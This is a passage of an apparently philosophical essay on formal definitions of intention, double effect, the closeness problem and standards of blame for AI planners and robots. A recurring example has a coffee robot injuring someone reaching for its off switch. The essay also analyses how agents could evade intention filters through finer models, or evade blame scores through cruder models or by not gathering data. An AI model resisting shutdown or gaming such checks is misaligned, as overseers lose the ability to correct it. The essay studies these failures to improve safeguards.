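| Turning the trolley onto one person | The others still live, so the death is a side effect | The others still live, so the death is a side effect |
| Pushing a person in front of the trolley | The others die, so the death is a means | The trolley still stops, so the death is a side effect |
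| Injuring the person at the switch | The robot still makes coffee, so the injury is a side effect | The robot goes off, so the injury is a means |

Checking whether a plan would still work without the victim detects when an agent uses someone as a means, but not when it removes someone who is in the way. This gap is dangerous for an artificial agent because the people in its way may be the ones trying to correct it. Checking whether the plan would still work without the harm detects these cases too. But if the model records the death separately from the collision, this second test misses the case of pushing someone in front of a trolley to stop it, because the plan needs only the collision.

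A designer could run both tests and reject any plan that fails either. The deletion test would have to apply only when the benefit goes to somebody other than the victim, because otherwise it would rule out the drug that causes hair loss.

Another option is to replace HERA's handwritten list of intentions with a definition like Ward and colleagues', on which an agent intends its means as well as its ends. The robot would then intend the injury, because it wouldn't need to attack if the person were going to be injured anyway. The doctrine's second and third conditions would merge.

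### What people judge

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used their definition of intention to predict which actions people find permissible. They showed 100 online participants 11 versions of the basic trolley case, with one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother, on each track. In every version the agent, Hank, threw the switch. Participants said whether throwing it was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track.

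The model first estimates P, the probability that Hank intended harm, from his choice and from assumptions about what people tend to want. It combines this with Δ, the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

permissibility = 0.8 × 1/(1 + e^(−7(0.3 − P))) + 0.2 × 1/(1 + e^(−0.3Δ))

If Hank kills one person to save five, Δ is 4. The score is about 0.80 when P is 0.1 but falls to 0.31 when P is 0.5, although the same number of people live and die.

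The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with participants' answers, and a version with three of its five adjustable parameters still reached 0.95. The paper plots the predictions of a model without the intention term but gives no correlation for it. That model cannot match all of the participants' answers, because it gives every one-for-one exchange a score of 0.5, whether the victim is a stranger or Hank's brother, and participants found it less permissible to kill the brother.

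This experiment is good evidence that people consider what an agent wants, but weak evidence for double effect. The doctrine's distinctive claim is about agents who cause harm only as a means to something good. In this experiment, an agent who intended harm wanted somebody dead. Every version had the same two tracks, and nobody's body stopped the trolley in any of them.

Marc Hauser and colleagues came closer to testing that claim in 2007, with two versions of the loop. In one, the man's body stops the trolley. In the other, a heavy object behind him would stop it anyway, so his death is a side effect. More people accepted turning the trolley in the second version, although the number of deaths was the same and neither version involved pushing anyone.

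A model of permissibility may be a poor guide to how much punishment people will think an agent deserves, because Fiery Cushman found that judgments of punishment depend more on the resulting harm than judgments of permissibility do. His 2008 experiments separately varied what an agent wanted, what it believed would happen and what did happen. People blamed an agent less for a failed attempt if the victim then suffered the same harm from an unrelated cause, though that harm is not evidence of the agent's state of mind.

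A finding by the philosopher Joshua Knobe raises a different difficulty. In his 2003 experiment, participants read about a company chairman who approves a new programme to make money. He knows that it will also affect the environment, but he doesn't care about that. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a collection of classic experiments recreated for AI agents, 82 percent of participants said that he harmed the environment intentionally when the effect was bad, but only 23 percent said that he helped it intentionally when the effect was good. For a second story, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, the figures were 77 and 30 percent.

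The doctrine is supposed to use intention to explain which harms are wrong, so it risks being circular if people call a harm intentional partly because they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who turns the trolley onto a man to save a wildflower. Many people would say this agent intended to kill the man, but wouldn't say so of an agent who did the same thing to save five people.

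Under Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, the wildflower case may have a more innocent explanation. Few people value a flower above a life, so the choice is evidence that the agent wanted the man dead. This can't explain Knobe's result, because participants are told that the chairman doesn't care. None of the formal definitions reproduces the asymmetry. Under the counterfactual definitions, the chairman intends neither effect, and if both were virtually certain, he obliquely intends both. This is a reason to use a formal definition in an automated test instead of asking people, or a program trained on their answers, what an agent did intentionally.

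Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the same asymmetry in small open language models. The models rated 80 stories about side effects, half harmful and half beneficial, on a scale where 10 means fully intentional. Before fine-tuning, three models rated harmful effects at most 0.51 points higher than beneficial ones. In the fine-tuned versions, the gap was 1.60 to 3.83 points, compared with 3.15 for people in an earlier study.

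Replacing the activations of a single layer with those of the original model almost eliminated the gap, but that doesn't make the ratings correct. A model that gave every side effect a 6 out of 10 would have no gap, and the fine-tuned models gave even beneficial side effects an average of more than 6.

### Does intention affect what an agent may do?

Thomson objected that, under the doctrine, agents must examine their own intentions to decide whether an act is permissible. In 1991 she imagined a pilot asking whether he may bomb a site when the raid would help win a just war but also kill children. She thought it would be strange to answer that it depends on the intention with which he would drop the bombs, because he needs to know about the target, the children and the war. T. M. Scanlon developed the objection in 2008, arguing that a bad intention shows a fault in how the agent decided what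 to do but doesn't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord unintentionally illustrate the problem with an example in which two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog. The first car has no goal of harming either. The second has learned the goal of killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that if each car hits the dog, only the first complies with the doctrine. But the second car should surely still hit the dog rather than the person, and its designers should worry about why it has that goal.

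Defenders can answer that an intention affects more than the moment of acting. Terror Bomber is prepared to send another plane if the children survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a similar reading of Aquinas, in which people who fight to kill will be more vicious than self-defence requires. So judging an intention is a way of judging everything the agent is prepared to do. This is a good reply when the agent is choosing a plan, but it doesn't help with the two cars if they would behave identically in this situation whatever happened next.

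Warren Quinn's defence of double effect focuses on the victim's role rather than the agent's mind. He distinguished harm that people suffer because the agent deliberately involves them in something to further its purpose from harm they suffer in other ways. The first kind needs a greater benefit to justify it, but it isn't always wrong. The question for the pilot is then whether his plan makes use of the children, which he can answer without examining his motives.

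Quinn's distinction fits the trolley cases but not all of the doctrine's traditional examples. Traditionally, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade is said to foresee his death but not intend it. Yet he uses his own body as a shield. Shelly Kagan pointed out that if somebody else had shoved him onto the grenade, we would say that this person intended the harm to him as a means. The soldier's act seems to be admirable because he chose it for himself, but none of the four conditions concerns consent.

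Other critics, including Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre, argue that the condition of proportion is too vague, and that more specific principles determine what is permissible. Philosophers often say that Strategic Bomber may bomb the plant if destroying it is important enough. The international rules of war also require attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and to warn them in advance when circumstances permit. A duty to warn the school doesn't follow from the claim that the school's destruction is a side effect.

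### Using the doctrine to constrain a planner

Scanlon's objection matters less to a designer than to the pilot, because a designer decides how an agent will deliberate, and Scanlon accepts that intentions matter when we assess deliberation. Even if permissibility doesn't depend on intention, a rule against plans that work by harming people can be a good design rule, since an agent whose plan relies on harm has a reason to make sure the harm happens.

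Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two uses for their test. A designer can build an agent that considers only actions that pass, or add the test as a separate layer that checks an existing system of any kind. The second use requires access to what the system intends and what it regards as forbidden. They say checking a complete black box is impossible, and that asking it about its intentions would mean relying on its honesty.

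A conventional planner provides much of this information because its goal is explicit. Its list of actions specifies the conditions that must hold before each action and the facts that the action adds or removes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest counting an effect as a means to a later one if some action in the plan requires the first effect and a later action produces the second.

That rule is based on the order of steps, not on whether one depends on another. If a robot spills water, mops it up and then makes coffee, the rule wrongly counts the spill as a means to the coffee, because mopping requires a wet floor. If a robber kills a guard and can then take the money only because the guard is dead, the death isn't a means on a literal reading, because the action that requires the death is the same one that produces the money. Tracing which effects each step requires would correct both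 mistakes.

The test should also apply to whole plans. In a trolley variant with two switches, the first step alone endangers five people to save one, but the complete plan harms nobody. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends ethical principles from single actions to plans and studies how hard the resulting judgements are to compute.

A plan can pass the test even when a better one is available. Suppose the switch in the basic trolley case has a third position that sends the trolley onto an empty track. Turning the trolley onto the one man still has a total utility of 4 in HERA and passes every clause. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formal clauses don't rule it out either, because they compare the action's utility with a threshold and not with the alternatives. The designer needs to add the requirement to minimise harm, for instance by having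 the planner choose the least harmful of the plans that pass and achieve the same good.

With the threshold γ at 0.5 and each death counted once, killing one person to save two passes F2, and so does killing 100 to save 101, because the net gain is 1 in both cases. If "proportionately grave" means that the benefit must be large relative to the harm, a ratio would express it better than a difference.

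An absolute ban on harmful means is too strict for many useful machines. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life uses the loss of the leg as a means, so HERA would forbid the operation for the same reason that it forbids lying to Mr Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it a misreading of the doctrine to think that causing harm as a means is always wrong. A designer could limit the ban to certain harms, such as killing, or to harming people who haven't consented and don't benefit. But these exceptions come from other moral principles, and the designer has to write them separately.

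Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their test can't handle uncertainty. Using expected utilities would repair F2, but not F4. Suppose a coffee robot's policy is to injure anyone who reaches for its switch, and there is a 0.3 chance that somebody will. The most likely outcome is that the robot makes coffee and hurts nobody, so a test applied only to that outcome would approve the policy. To rule the policy out, the test has to cover every setting the robot considers possible, including those in which somebody tries to switch it off.

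## How finely an outcome must be described

If a coffee robot knocks down somebody who is reaching for its off switch, it may intend to injure them or only to get them out of the way. Under the formal definitions, which of these it intends can depend on how many variables the modeller uses to describe what happens to the person, even when the robot and its plan are the same.

### The loop and the student

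Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss this problem in the loop variant of the trolley problem, where the five survive only because the trolley hits the man on the side track. The utilities are the same as in the basic case (−5 if the five die, −1 if the one man dies and −0.1 for pulling the lever), so pulling is again worth −1.1. The model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops before it reaches the five. The last two depend on the first.

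| Outcomes fixed as if the agent had pulled | Utility of not pulling | At least −1.1? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | No |
| The man dies | −5 − 1 = −6 | No |
| The trolley hits the man | −1 | Yes |
| The trolley stops in time | 0 | Yes |
| The trolley hits the man and he dies | −1 | Yes, but not minimal |
| The man dies and the trolley stops in time | −1 | Yes, but not minimal |

If the trolley were going to hit the man anyway, the agent would rather leave the lever alone, so it intends the hit. If the man were going to die anyway from another cause, the five would still be in danger and the agent would still pull the lever, so it doesn't intend his death.

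Suppose the modeller leaves out the hit and makes the stop depend directly on the man's death. Guaranteeing his death now also stops the trolley, so not pulling is worth −1 and the agent intends to kill him. The agent's action, its effects and the utilities are unchanged. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same answers in both models, because without uncertainty it reduces to the same calculation.

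An extra variable can also create an intention. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student decides whether to study for an exam. Studying has a utility of −1, but it gets her good grades, worth 10, and the grades get her a job, also worth 10. Studying is therworth 19 in total, and not studying is worth 0. She would study for either reward alone, so one would expect her to intend both. If she were guaranteed good grades, however, she would also get the job, so not studying would be worth 20 and she would not study. If she were guaranteed only the job, not studying would be worth 10 and she would still study. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to change her choice, so no minimal set includes the job.

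Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her. This works only if the 10 units move from the grades to the accomplishment. Guaranteeing both the accomplishment and the job then makes not studying worth 20, and guaranteeing only one makes it worth 10, so she intends both. If the 10 units stay with the grades, guaranteeing the accomplishment and the job makes not studying worth only 10, and she still doesn't intend to get the job. Whether she counts as studying to get a job thus depends on whether she values good grades for themselves or for the feeling they give her, which seems irrelevant.

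### How a detailed model can hide a harm

Suppose someone is about to switch the robot off. Coffee is worth 10 to the robot, the effort of knocking someone down subtracts 1, and the robot's designers have set a penalty of 2 for injuring anyone. Attacking the person is worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, and giving way is worth 0.

In a model with a single variable for the injury, the robot stays on only if it injures the person. If the injury were going to happen anyway, giving way would be worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot intends the injury. A more detailed model has separate variables for the fall and the injury. The fall keeps the robot running and causes the injury. If only the injury were guaranteed, the person would still switch the robot off, and giving way would be worth −2, so the robot intends the fall but not the injury. A filter that rejects any plan with an intended injury would reject the robot's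 plan under the first model and approve it under the second, although both predict the same injury.

A higher penalty doesn't help unless it is high enough to deter the attack altogether. Suppose a harm has its own variable, which affects only the agent's utility and can only lower it. Guaranteeing the harm can never make an alternative more attractive, so any set of outcomes that passes the test with the harm also passes without it. The minimality requirement therefore always removes the harm.

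A model can evade the filter even if nobody designed it to. A program that learns from experience may well represent falls and injuries separately, because people sometimes fall without getting hurt.

### The closeness problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the closeness problem and have mostly discussed it as an objection to the doctrine of double effect. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote Philippa Foot's example of a party of cavers whose large leader gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while floodwater rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite. Foot imagines them arguing that they don't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. She thought this argument ridiculous, but also thought defenders of the doctrine would struggle to say which effects are close enough to an agent's aim to count as part of it.

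Bennett (1981), in *Morality and Consequences*, shows that the cavers' argument follows from a reasonable test of intention. He asks whether a bomber would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on which of his other beliefs we change:

- If we change nothing else, Terror Bomber still expects enemy morale to collapse, and neither bomber cancels his raid.
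- If we also change his beliefs about what must have happened earlier, Strategic Bomber concludes that the munitions plant will survive too, and both cancel.
- If we change only his beliefs about what the civilians' survival would lead to, Terror Bomber cancels and Strategic Bomber doesn't.

Only the last version distinguishes between the two men. It also matches how an intervention on a causal model works, because intervening on a variable changes its effects but not its causes.

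But Terror Bomber only needs the victims' bodies to be inoperative for long enough that people believe they are dead and the war ends sooner. If the victims came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have worked. By Bennett's test, he therefore doesn't intend their deaths, even though he knows he can't make them appear dead without killing them. Likewise, an arsonist intends a building to be in ashes only until the insurer pays.

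Bennett calls these results absurd, but he also gives an example in which such a fine distinction is correct. A politician breaks up a trade union so that it can't call a strike in December. He is sure that the union will never recover, but he would have done the same if he had expected it to recover in January. We can reasonably say that he intended to disable the union for a month and merely foresaw its permanent end. A rule that always merged temporary and permanent effects would get this case wrong.

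*Plans and their Accomplishment* replies that Terror Bomber intends the deaths because killing the civilians is his chosen means of making them seem dead. In a causal model, this holds if the victims seem dead because they are dead, since guaranteeing their deaths then also guarantees the appearance. It fails if the explosion causes the deaths and the appearance separately. The first model is more natural, but Bennett could still divide each death into being dead until the war ends and being dead afterwards. The reply doesn't help with the loop case either, because the man would stop the trolley even if he survived the collision. The paper concedes that more sophisticated cases need a different answer.

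### Where to draw the line

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the variables that the agent can represent separately. They say the model without a variable for the hit is appropriate if the agent can't even imagine hitting the man without killing him. Bennett discusses a similar idea from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, that someone who thinks of two effects only as a single unit can't intend one without the other. Bennett replies that separating them takes very little thought. The arsonist need only have imagined the fire reversing, like a film run backwards, after the insurer pays, and asking him about it would be enough to make him imagine it.

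The suggestion also has the perverse consequence that two agents can pull the lever in the loop case for the same reason, yet only one intends to kill, because the other has considered that a man might survive a collision. A planning program could likewise intend fewer harms by learning a more detailed model, without acting any differently.

In Beddor and Goldstein's *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, the level of detail depends on the options the agent is choosing between, since an agent can't intend an outcome that occurs in only part of an option. If the possibilities include one where the man survives being hit, his death occurs in only part of the option of pulling the lever, so the agent doesn't intend it. If no such possibility is included, the agent intends his death, but by the same reasoning it also intends the death in the basic trolley case. Beddor and Goldstein leave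 open whether to include only what the agent believes possible or a wider range of circumstances, and that choice can determine whether the agent counts as intending the man's death.

Another approach distinguishes what an event causes from what it constitutes. FitzPatrick (2006) argues in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* that an effect is too close to count as merely foreseen if the intended means constitutes it. Blowing a man to pieces constitutes his death rather than causing it later. On this view, a causal model shouldn't have separate variables for the two, since no intervention could blow him to pieces and leave him alive. This approach works well for the cave but less well for the loop or the robot, because people can survive collisions and can fall without being injured, so these events cause the harm rather than constitute it.

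The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2020) rejects the principle behind this solution, arguing that we can intend something under one description but not under another, even when both describe the same thing. Bennett makes a similar point about a man who kills his wife by pulling a trigger. Pulling the trigger may be the same act as killing her, but the man may have intended only to pull the trigger. The example is most convincing if he didn't know what would happen, so one could limit the principle to what the agent knows, though Pruss thinks it is false even then. He may be right about the ordinary concept of intention, but a designer could still adopt the principle as a rule, just as criminal lawyers treat near-certain side effects as intended without claiming that anyone aimed at them.

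Counting all near-certain effects as intended would cover the cave, the loop, Terror Bomber and the robot. But Strategic Bomber is just as certain that civilians will die, so the rule would count those deaths as intended too. Bennett points out that this gives up the distinction between the two bombers, which defenders of double effect wanted to preserve.

### Involving the victim

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) tries to avoid the question of closeness by asking whether the agent intended to involve the victim in something that led to harm, not whether it intended the harm itself.

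To apply Quinn's test to a causal model, we can look for an intended variable that describes something happening to a person, then check whether an arrow leads from it to a harm. This gives the expected answers in the detailed models. In the loop case, the agent intends the trolley to hit the man, and the hit kills him. The robot intends the person to fall, and the fall injures them. In the basic trolley case, the agent doesn't need anything to happen to the man.

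Quinn's version also fits what people say about such cases. *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (Simon Fitzpatrick, 2014) considers an agent who pushes a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. The man's injuries don't explain why the agent pushed him, and the agent would be happy if the man were unhurt. On a strict account of intention, the agent therefore doesn't intend to harm him, and double effect gives no reason to consider the push worse than throwing a switch to divert the trolley. Yet participants in many studies tend to accept the switch and reject the push, and most studies find the same pattern when the agent drops the man by pressing a button. Fitzpatrick concludes that Quinn's version is the most plausible account of how people judge, which leaves open whether they judge correctly.

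Fischer and colleagues describe a case in which Quinn's test seems too broad. Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he gets Sam to leave by lying to him about some music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows drunk drivers are racing nearby and foresees that one of them will kill Sam. He fails the test because he deliberately involves Sam in his plan and Sam dies as a result. But Jack only needed Sam to be somewhere else, so the death looks like a side effect.

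One could narrow the test by requiring that the harm come from exactly the feature that served the agent's purpose. Sam's absence from the library served Jack's purpose, but the drive killed Sam. But Terror Bomber would then pass too, since he needed the civilians to seem dead, and seeming dead didn't hurt them. Defenders of Quinn would again have to say how close the useful feature must be to the harm.

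The test can also be too narrow. Fischer and colleagues imagine a bomber who knows that his plane's final approach will create an optical illusion that will convince the enemy leaders their city has been destroyed. Once the approach begins, an automatic system will drop the bombs whatever he does. His plan doesn't need anything to happen to the civilians, so he passes the test, though he seems no better than the other terror bombers.

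Pruss adds that Foot's cavers could claim they intend only to disperse a cloud of molecules, a description that doesn't mention the man. One could answer that the molecules make up his body, so anyone who knowingly intends to disperse them intends to disperse him. But that answer relies on the principle about constitution, and anyone who accepts that principle can use FitzPatrick's solution and doesn't need Quinn's.

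Bennett concludes that the difference between intended means and foreseen side effects shouldn't have a fundamental place in morality. He accepts that people usually agree about particular cases, and that this agreement justifies talking about intended means, but he can't find a clear theory that gives the answers people agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution has emerged, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of the objection remains unsolved. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) tries to answer the objection but agrees that a criterion of closeness is extremely difficult to find.

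A jury can manage with agreement about cases. An automated filter can't, because it needs a rule for cases that nobody has considered yet.

### Who chooses the variables for a machine

The simplest option is to let designers choose how finely to describe an outcome. HERA, a software library that tests robots' plans against the doctrine of double effect, leaves this choice to the modeller. Designers know what their system is supposed to do, but they usually also want it to pass the test, and adding one variable to the model can reclassify an intended harm as a side effect.

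Ward and colleagues, like *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, hold that intention depends on how the agent sees the world, and using the agent's own variables fits this principle. A model with a single variable for Louis's uncle and the pedestrian he ran over, for instance, would wrongly imply that Louis intended to kill the pedestrian.

But a neural network doesn't come with a list of variables. In one of Ward and colleagues' tests, the language model GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user named the explosive and claimed to know already how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with the explosive until the user named it, just as Louis didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or it may have understood from the start, and the new wording may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against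 harm. The refusal therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive, as a naive reading would imply.

Better knowledge of the network's internal workings might not settle what it intends. Research on causal abstraction studies when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. Roughly, the simple model has to predict the same results as the detailed one for every intervention it can express. Both models of the loop meet this standard if we read the single variable in the simpler one as "the trolley hits and kills the man". Setting it to 1 corresponds to making the trolley hit him in the detailed model, and in both models he dies and the trolley stops. The simpler model cannot represent him dying without being hit. Two models can therefore both summarize the same network accurately and still imply that it has different intentions.

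Courts have an advantage because the law names the relevant outcomes in advance, such as death or serious injury. A court may still have to decide whether someone who intends a trolley to hit a man also intends to injure him seriously, but the answer doesn't depend on how detailed the defendant's model is.

A definition could combine these approaches by taking the descriptions from the law and the probabilities from the agent. An agent would then count as intending a harm if it intends something to happen to a person and is almost sure that this will cause a harm on the law's list. This definition covers the loop and robot cases but not the basic trolley case. It also covers Jack, which seems an acceptable drawback. It doesn't cover the bomber with the optical illusion, so a separate rule about near-certain side effects would still be needed.

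The combined rule also fails for a robot that can't tell people from other obstacles. The robot has no beliefs about injuring anyone, so it would satisfy the rule no matter how many people it knocked down. To blame the robot or its designers, one would have to show that they should have foreseen the injuries.

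## Whose beliefs decide what was foreseeable

A warehouse robot that can't tell people from other obstacles is not blameworthy for knocking someone down if its own beliefs determine what was foreseeable. The formal definitions don't require this conclusion. The definition of degree of blameworthiness, for example, accepts any probability distribution over settings, so somebody has to decide whose distribution to use.

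Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that the agent's own probability distribution is sometimes the wrong one for judging blame. In one of their examples, a man who drinks several bottles of beer, goes for a drive and runs over a pedestrian may have sincerely thought an accident unlikely. In another, a doctor prescribes a drug that he honestly believes is harmless, and it kills a patient with a heart condition. The doctor had received literature warning about this side effect but was too lazy to read it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read it.

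The doctor lacked information he could have obtained, whereas the driver knew as well as anyone that drinking makes driving dangerous but judged the risk badly. A defender of the subjective standard can account for the driver's case by asking what he believed before his first drink, when he probably knew that he was about to make himself dangerous. This doesn't work for the doctor, unless he realised that he was taking a chance by leaving the warnings unread.

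### Three probabilities for one act

Suppose the warehouse robot can carry a load along a corridor or across an empty yard. The routes are otherwise equivalent, but nobody can get hurt in the yard. The robot takes the corridor and injures a worker. It had put the chance of an injury at 0.01. Its sensor records, which show how often people walk there, supported a figure of 0.2. A competent safety assessor would also have found out that the shift changes at that hour, and would have estimated 0.5.

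Since the yard removes all the risk at no extra cost, the degree of blameworthiness equals the probability of an injury in the corridor.

| Whose probability | Evidence behind it | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own | What the robot made of its data | 0.01 − 0 = 0.01 |
| The one it should have had | The same data, properly analysed | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 |
| A competent assessor's | The data, plus facts a careful person would have collected | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

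The act, the harm and the alternative are the same in every row. We can attribute 0.01 of the assessor's 0.5 to a risk the robot knowingly took, 0.19 to its poor use of its data and 0.3 to facts that nobody gave it. The programmers who wrote the robot's prediction software may be at fault for the 0.19, and the warehouse manager who never told the robot about the shifts may be at fault for the 0.3.

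An objective standard has to specify which evidence counts and how much skill to expect in interpreting it. If it used all the facts, the probability that the worker would be in the robot's way would be 1 or 0, and every unlucky agent would be fully blameworthy.

An objective standard can also be too lenient. Suppose the robot had estimated the chance of an injury at 0.5 and taken the corridor anyway, when a competent assessor would have estimated it at 0.01. Under the assessor's estimate, the robot's degree of blameworthiness is 0.01, even though it accepted what it believed was an even chance of hurting somebody. Using the higher of the two estimates would cover both an agent that carelessly underestimates a risk and one that acts despite believing the risk is high, but the formula doesn't require this.

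### Knowing how to prevent the harm

Beckers's condition for responsibility and most of the definitions of intention depend on what the agent believed. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) uses knowledge instead of belief and leaves out probabilities. It defines an agent as blameable for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent knew how to prevent it.

In one example, a self-driving truck's brakes fail as it approaches a junction where it should give way to a car. The car's driver sees the truck's flashing lights but can't tell how fast it is going. She can avoid a slow truck by accelerating and a fast one by slowing down. The truck is slow, but she slows down and they collide. She knew she had a way to prevent the collision but didn't know which action it was, so she is not blameable. A self-driving car that did the same would be blameable, because the truck broadcasts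 its exact speed by radio and the car would have known to accelerate.

Formally, a group of agents (or a single agent) is blameable for φ if

1. φ is true, and
2. the group had a joint action that would have prevented φ in every initial state that it could not distinguish from the actual one.

One of Naumov and Tao's axioms implies that anyone who is blameable for an outcome knew beforehand that they would be blameable if it happened. Under an objective standard, the doctor who didn't read the warnings could be blameable without having known this.

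Leaving out probabilities makes the rule too lenient in some cases. Suppose the driver is 99 percent sure that the truck is slow, and slows down anyway. By her own estimate, the probability of a collision is 0.99 if she slows down and 0.01 if she accelerates. Costs aside, her degree of blameworthiness is 0.98. Under Naumov and Tao's rule she still isn't blameable, because accelerating might not have prevented a collision.

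In other cases the rule is too harsh, because an agent can be blameable for a harm it knew how to prevent even if it had no reason to expect that harm. Suppose a drug has a fatal side effect that nobody has ever reported. A doctor who prescribes it is blameable if the patient dies from it, because the doctor knew how to prevent the death, namely by not prescribing the drug. The logic has no easy way to excuse this doctor, because its agents can be uncertain but always regard what actually happens as possible. For the same reason, the logic can't represent a robot that never considered that an obstacle might be a person.

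### Rewards for not looking

The self-driving car is blameable only because it can receive the truck's speed by radio. A manufacturer who wanted to avoid blame could leave out the receiver. Any standard that depends on what the agent knew or believed creates a similar incentive. If designers train the warehouse robot to keep its blame score low, and the score is calculated from the robot's own estimates, it can learn to avoid the corridor or to underestimate the risk. A program with no variable for injuries scores 0 whatever it does. An agent can therefore evade this test by having a cruder model, unlike a filter for intended harms, which it could evade by having a more detailed model.

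Judging the robot's earlier decision not to check for people doesn't help. If the robot believed the chance of an injury was 0.01, then by its own estimate, checking could have reduced the risk by at most 0.01, so its degree of blameworthiness for not checking is no higher than for taking the corridor.

Judging the robot by the evidence it had, which supported a probability of 0.2, removes the incentive to ignore data. It still leaves an incentive not to collect data, because a robot without sensors has no records to be judged by. Only the assessor's probability doesn't depend on what the robot and its designers choose to find out.

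The usual objection to judging people by what a reasonable person would have foreseen is that it is unfair to those who can't do any better. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes an 1837 case, *Vaughan v. Menlove*, in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, and he then built a chimney inside it. The haystack caught fire and the neighbour's property burned down. The man argued that he wasn't intelligent enough to have foreseen this, but the court held him to the standard of a reasonable person and ordered him to pay.

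The objection is weaker for machines, since a robot suffers no injustice when its manufacturer has to pay damages. But an objective standard is of limited practical use to a robot that is supposed to minimise blame, because the robot can use only its own probabilities when it chooses a route. Its designers can still use the assessor's probabilities when they train and test it, and penalise it for underestimating risks.

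### Judging the people behind the machine

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that today's AI systems do not have intentions in the way people do. Laws that make liability depend on intention might therefore leave nobody liable for what these systems do. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that the people who design, maintain or deploy a program be liable for failing to take reasonable care in cases where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly.

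Under this proposal, courts would judge the foresight of a reasonable designer, company or user, depending on the role each played. In one of Ayres and Balkin's examples, somebody asks a language model to list a man's crimes and it invents some. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a defectively designed product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care over its training data, filters and testing. They would not compare it to a careless journalist, because models don't research a story before publishing it. A user who publishes the list would have to take reasonable steps to verify it first, because a reasonable person would know that the model might make things up.

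The main argument for subjective standards is that they protect freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in online threat cases must show that the defendant had some understanding that the statements were threatening. Otherwise, people who were unsure whether their speech was legal might censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that an AI program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself for fear of a lawsuit.

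But the people who design and use these programs may well do so, and this is the main objection to the proposal. A public figure who sues a human author for defamation must show that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the designer of a language model is liable for mere carelessness, the designer's safest response may be to make the model refuse to discuss public figures. Ayres and Balkin think a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid discouraging useful innovation, but whether it is depends on how much care courts consider reasonable.

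The presumption about intention has a different drawback. Suppose a program burned down Bob's garage for the insurance, with Alice's car inside. Under this presumption, the program would count as intending to destroy the car as well as to collect the money. This does no harm if a court only has to decide who pays for the car, but it would be unhelpful to an engineer who needed to know which outcomes the program was pursuing.

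### Harm that arrives in an unexpected way

Rane uses a 1949 American case, *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, to answer a developer who might accept an objective standard but argue that nobody could have predicted what the system did. A young man was cleaning his employer's coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat with gasoline-soaked fur ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back into the machine, which exploded. The court held the company liable even though nobody could have foreseen the burning rat, because an explosion is the kind of accident one should expect from using gasoline near a flame.

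By the same reasoning, Rane argues, people who deploy a type of AI model that often behaves erratically can foresee erratic behaviour, even if they can't foresee what form it will take. The standard applies to the system's conduct, which courts would compare with that of a reasonable person in the same circumstances, but the humans behind the system bear the responsibility. (A reasonable person is not an average person, who may sometimes text while driving.)

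In the formula for blameworthiness, the rat matters only if the modeller includes it in the outcome φ. Suppose cleaning with gasoline had a 0.1 chance of causing an explosion and a 0.000001 chance of causing one through a burning rat, and that soap would have been safe and just as cheap. The company's degree of blameworthiness is then 0.1 for the explosion but only 0.000001 for the explosion caused by a rat. The court sensibly chose the first description. But "erratic behaviour" is a much wider category than "an explosion". With an outcome that broad, almost everything a model does is foreseeable, and the test no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones.

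Rane acknowledges other limits. Programs that play Go or predict how proteins fold are useful because they find solutions that people wouldn't. Ideas of what is reasonable vary between places, so a system built in the United States to spot poachers in African national parks might not account for farmers who shoot predators to protect their livestock. The human standard can also be too low for a machine. The self-driving car that receives the truck's speed by radio can foresee a collision that no reasonable driver could.

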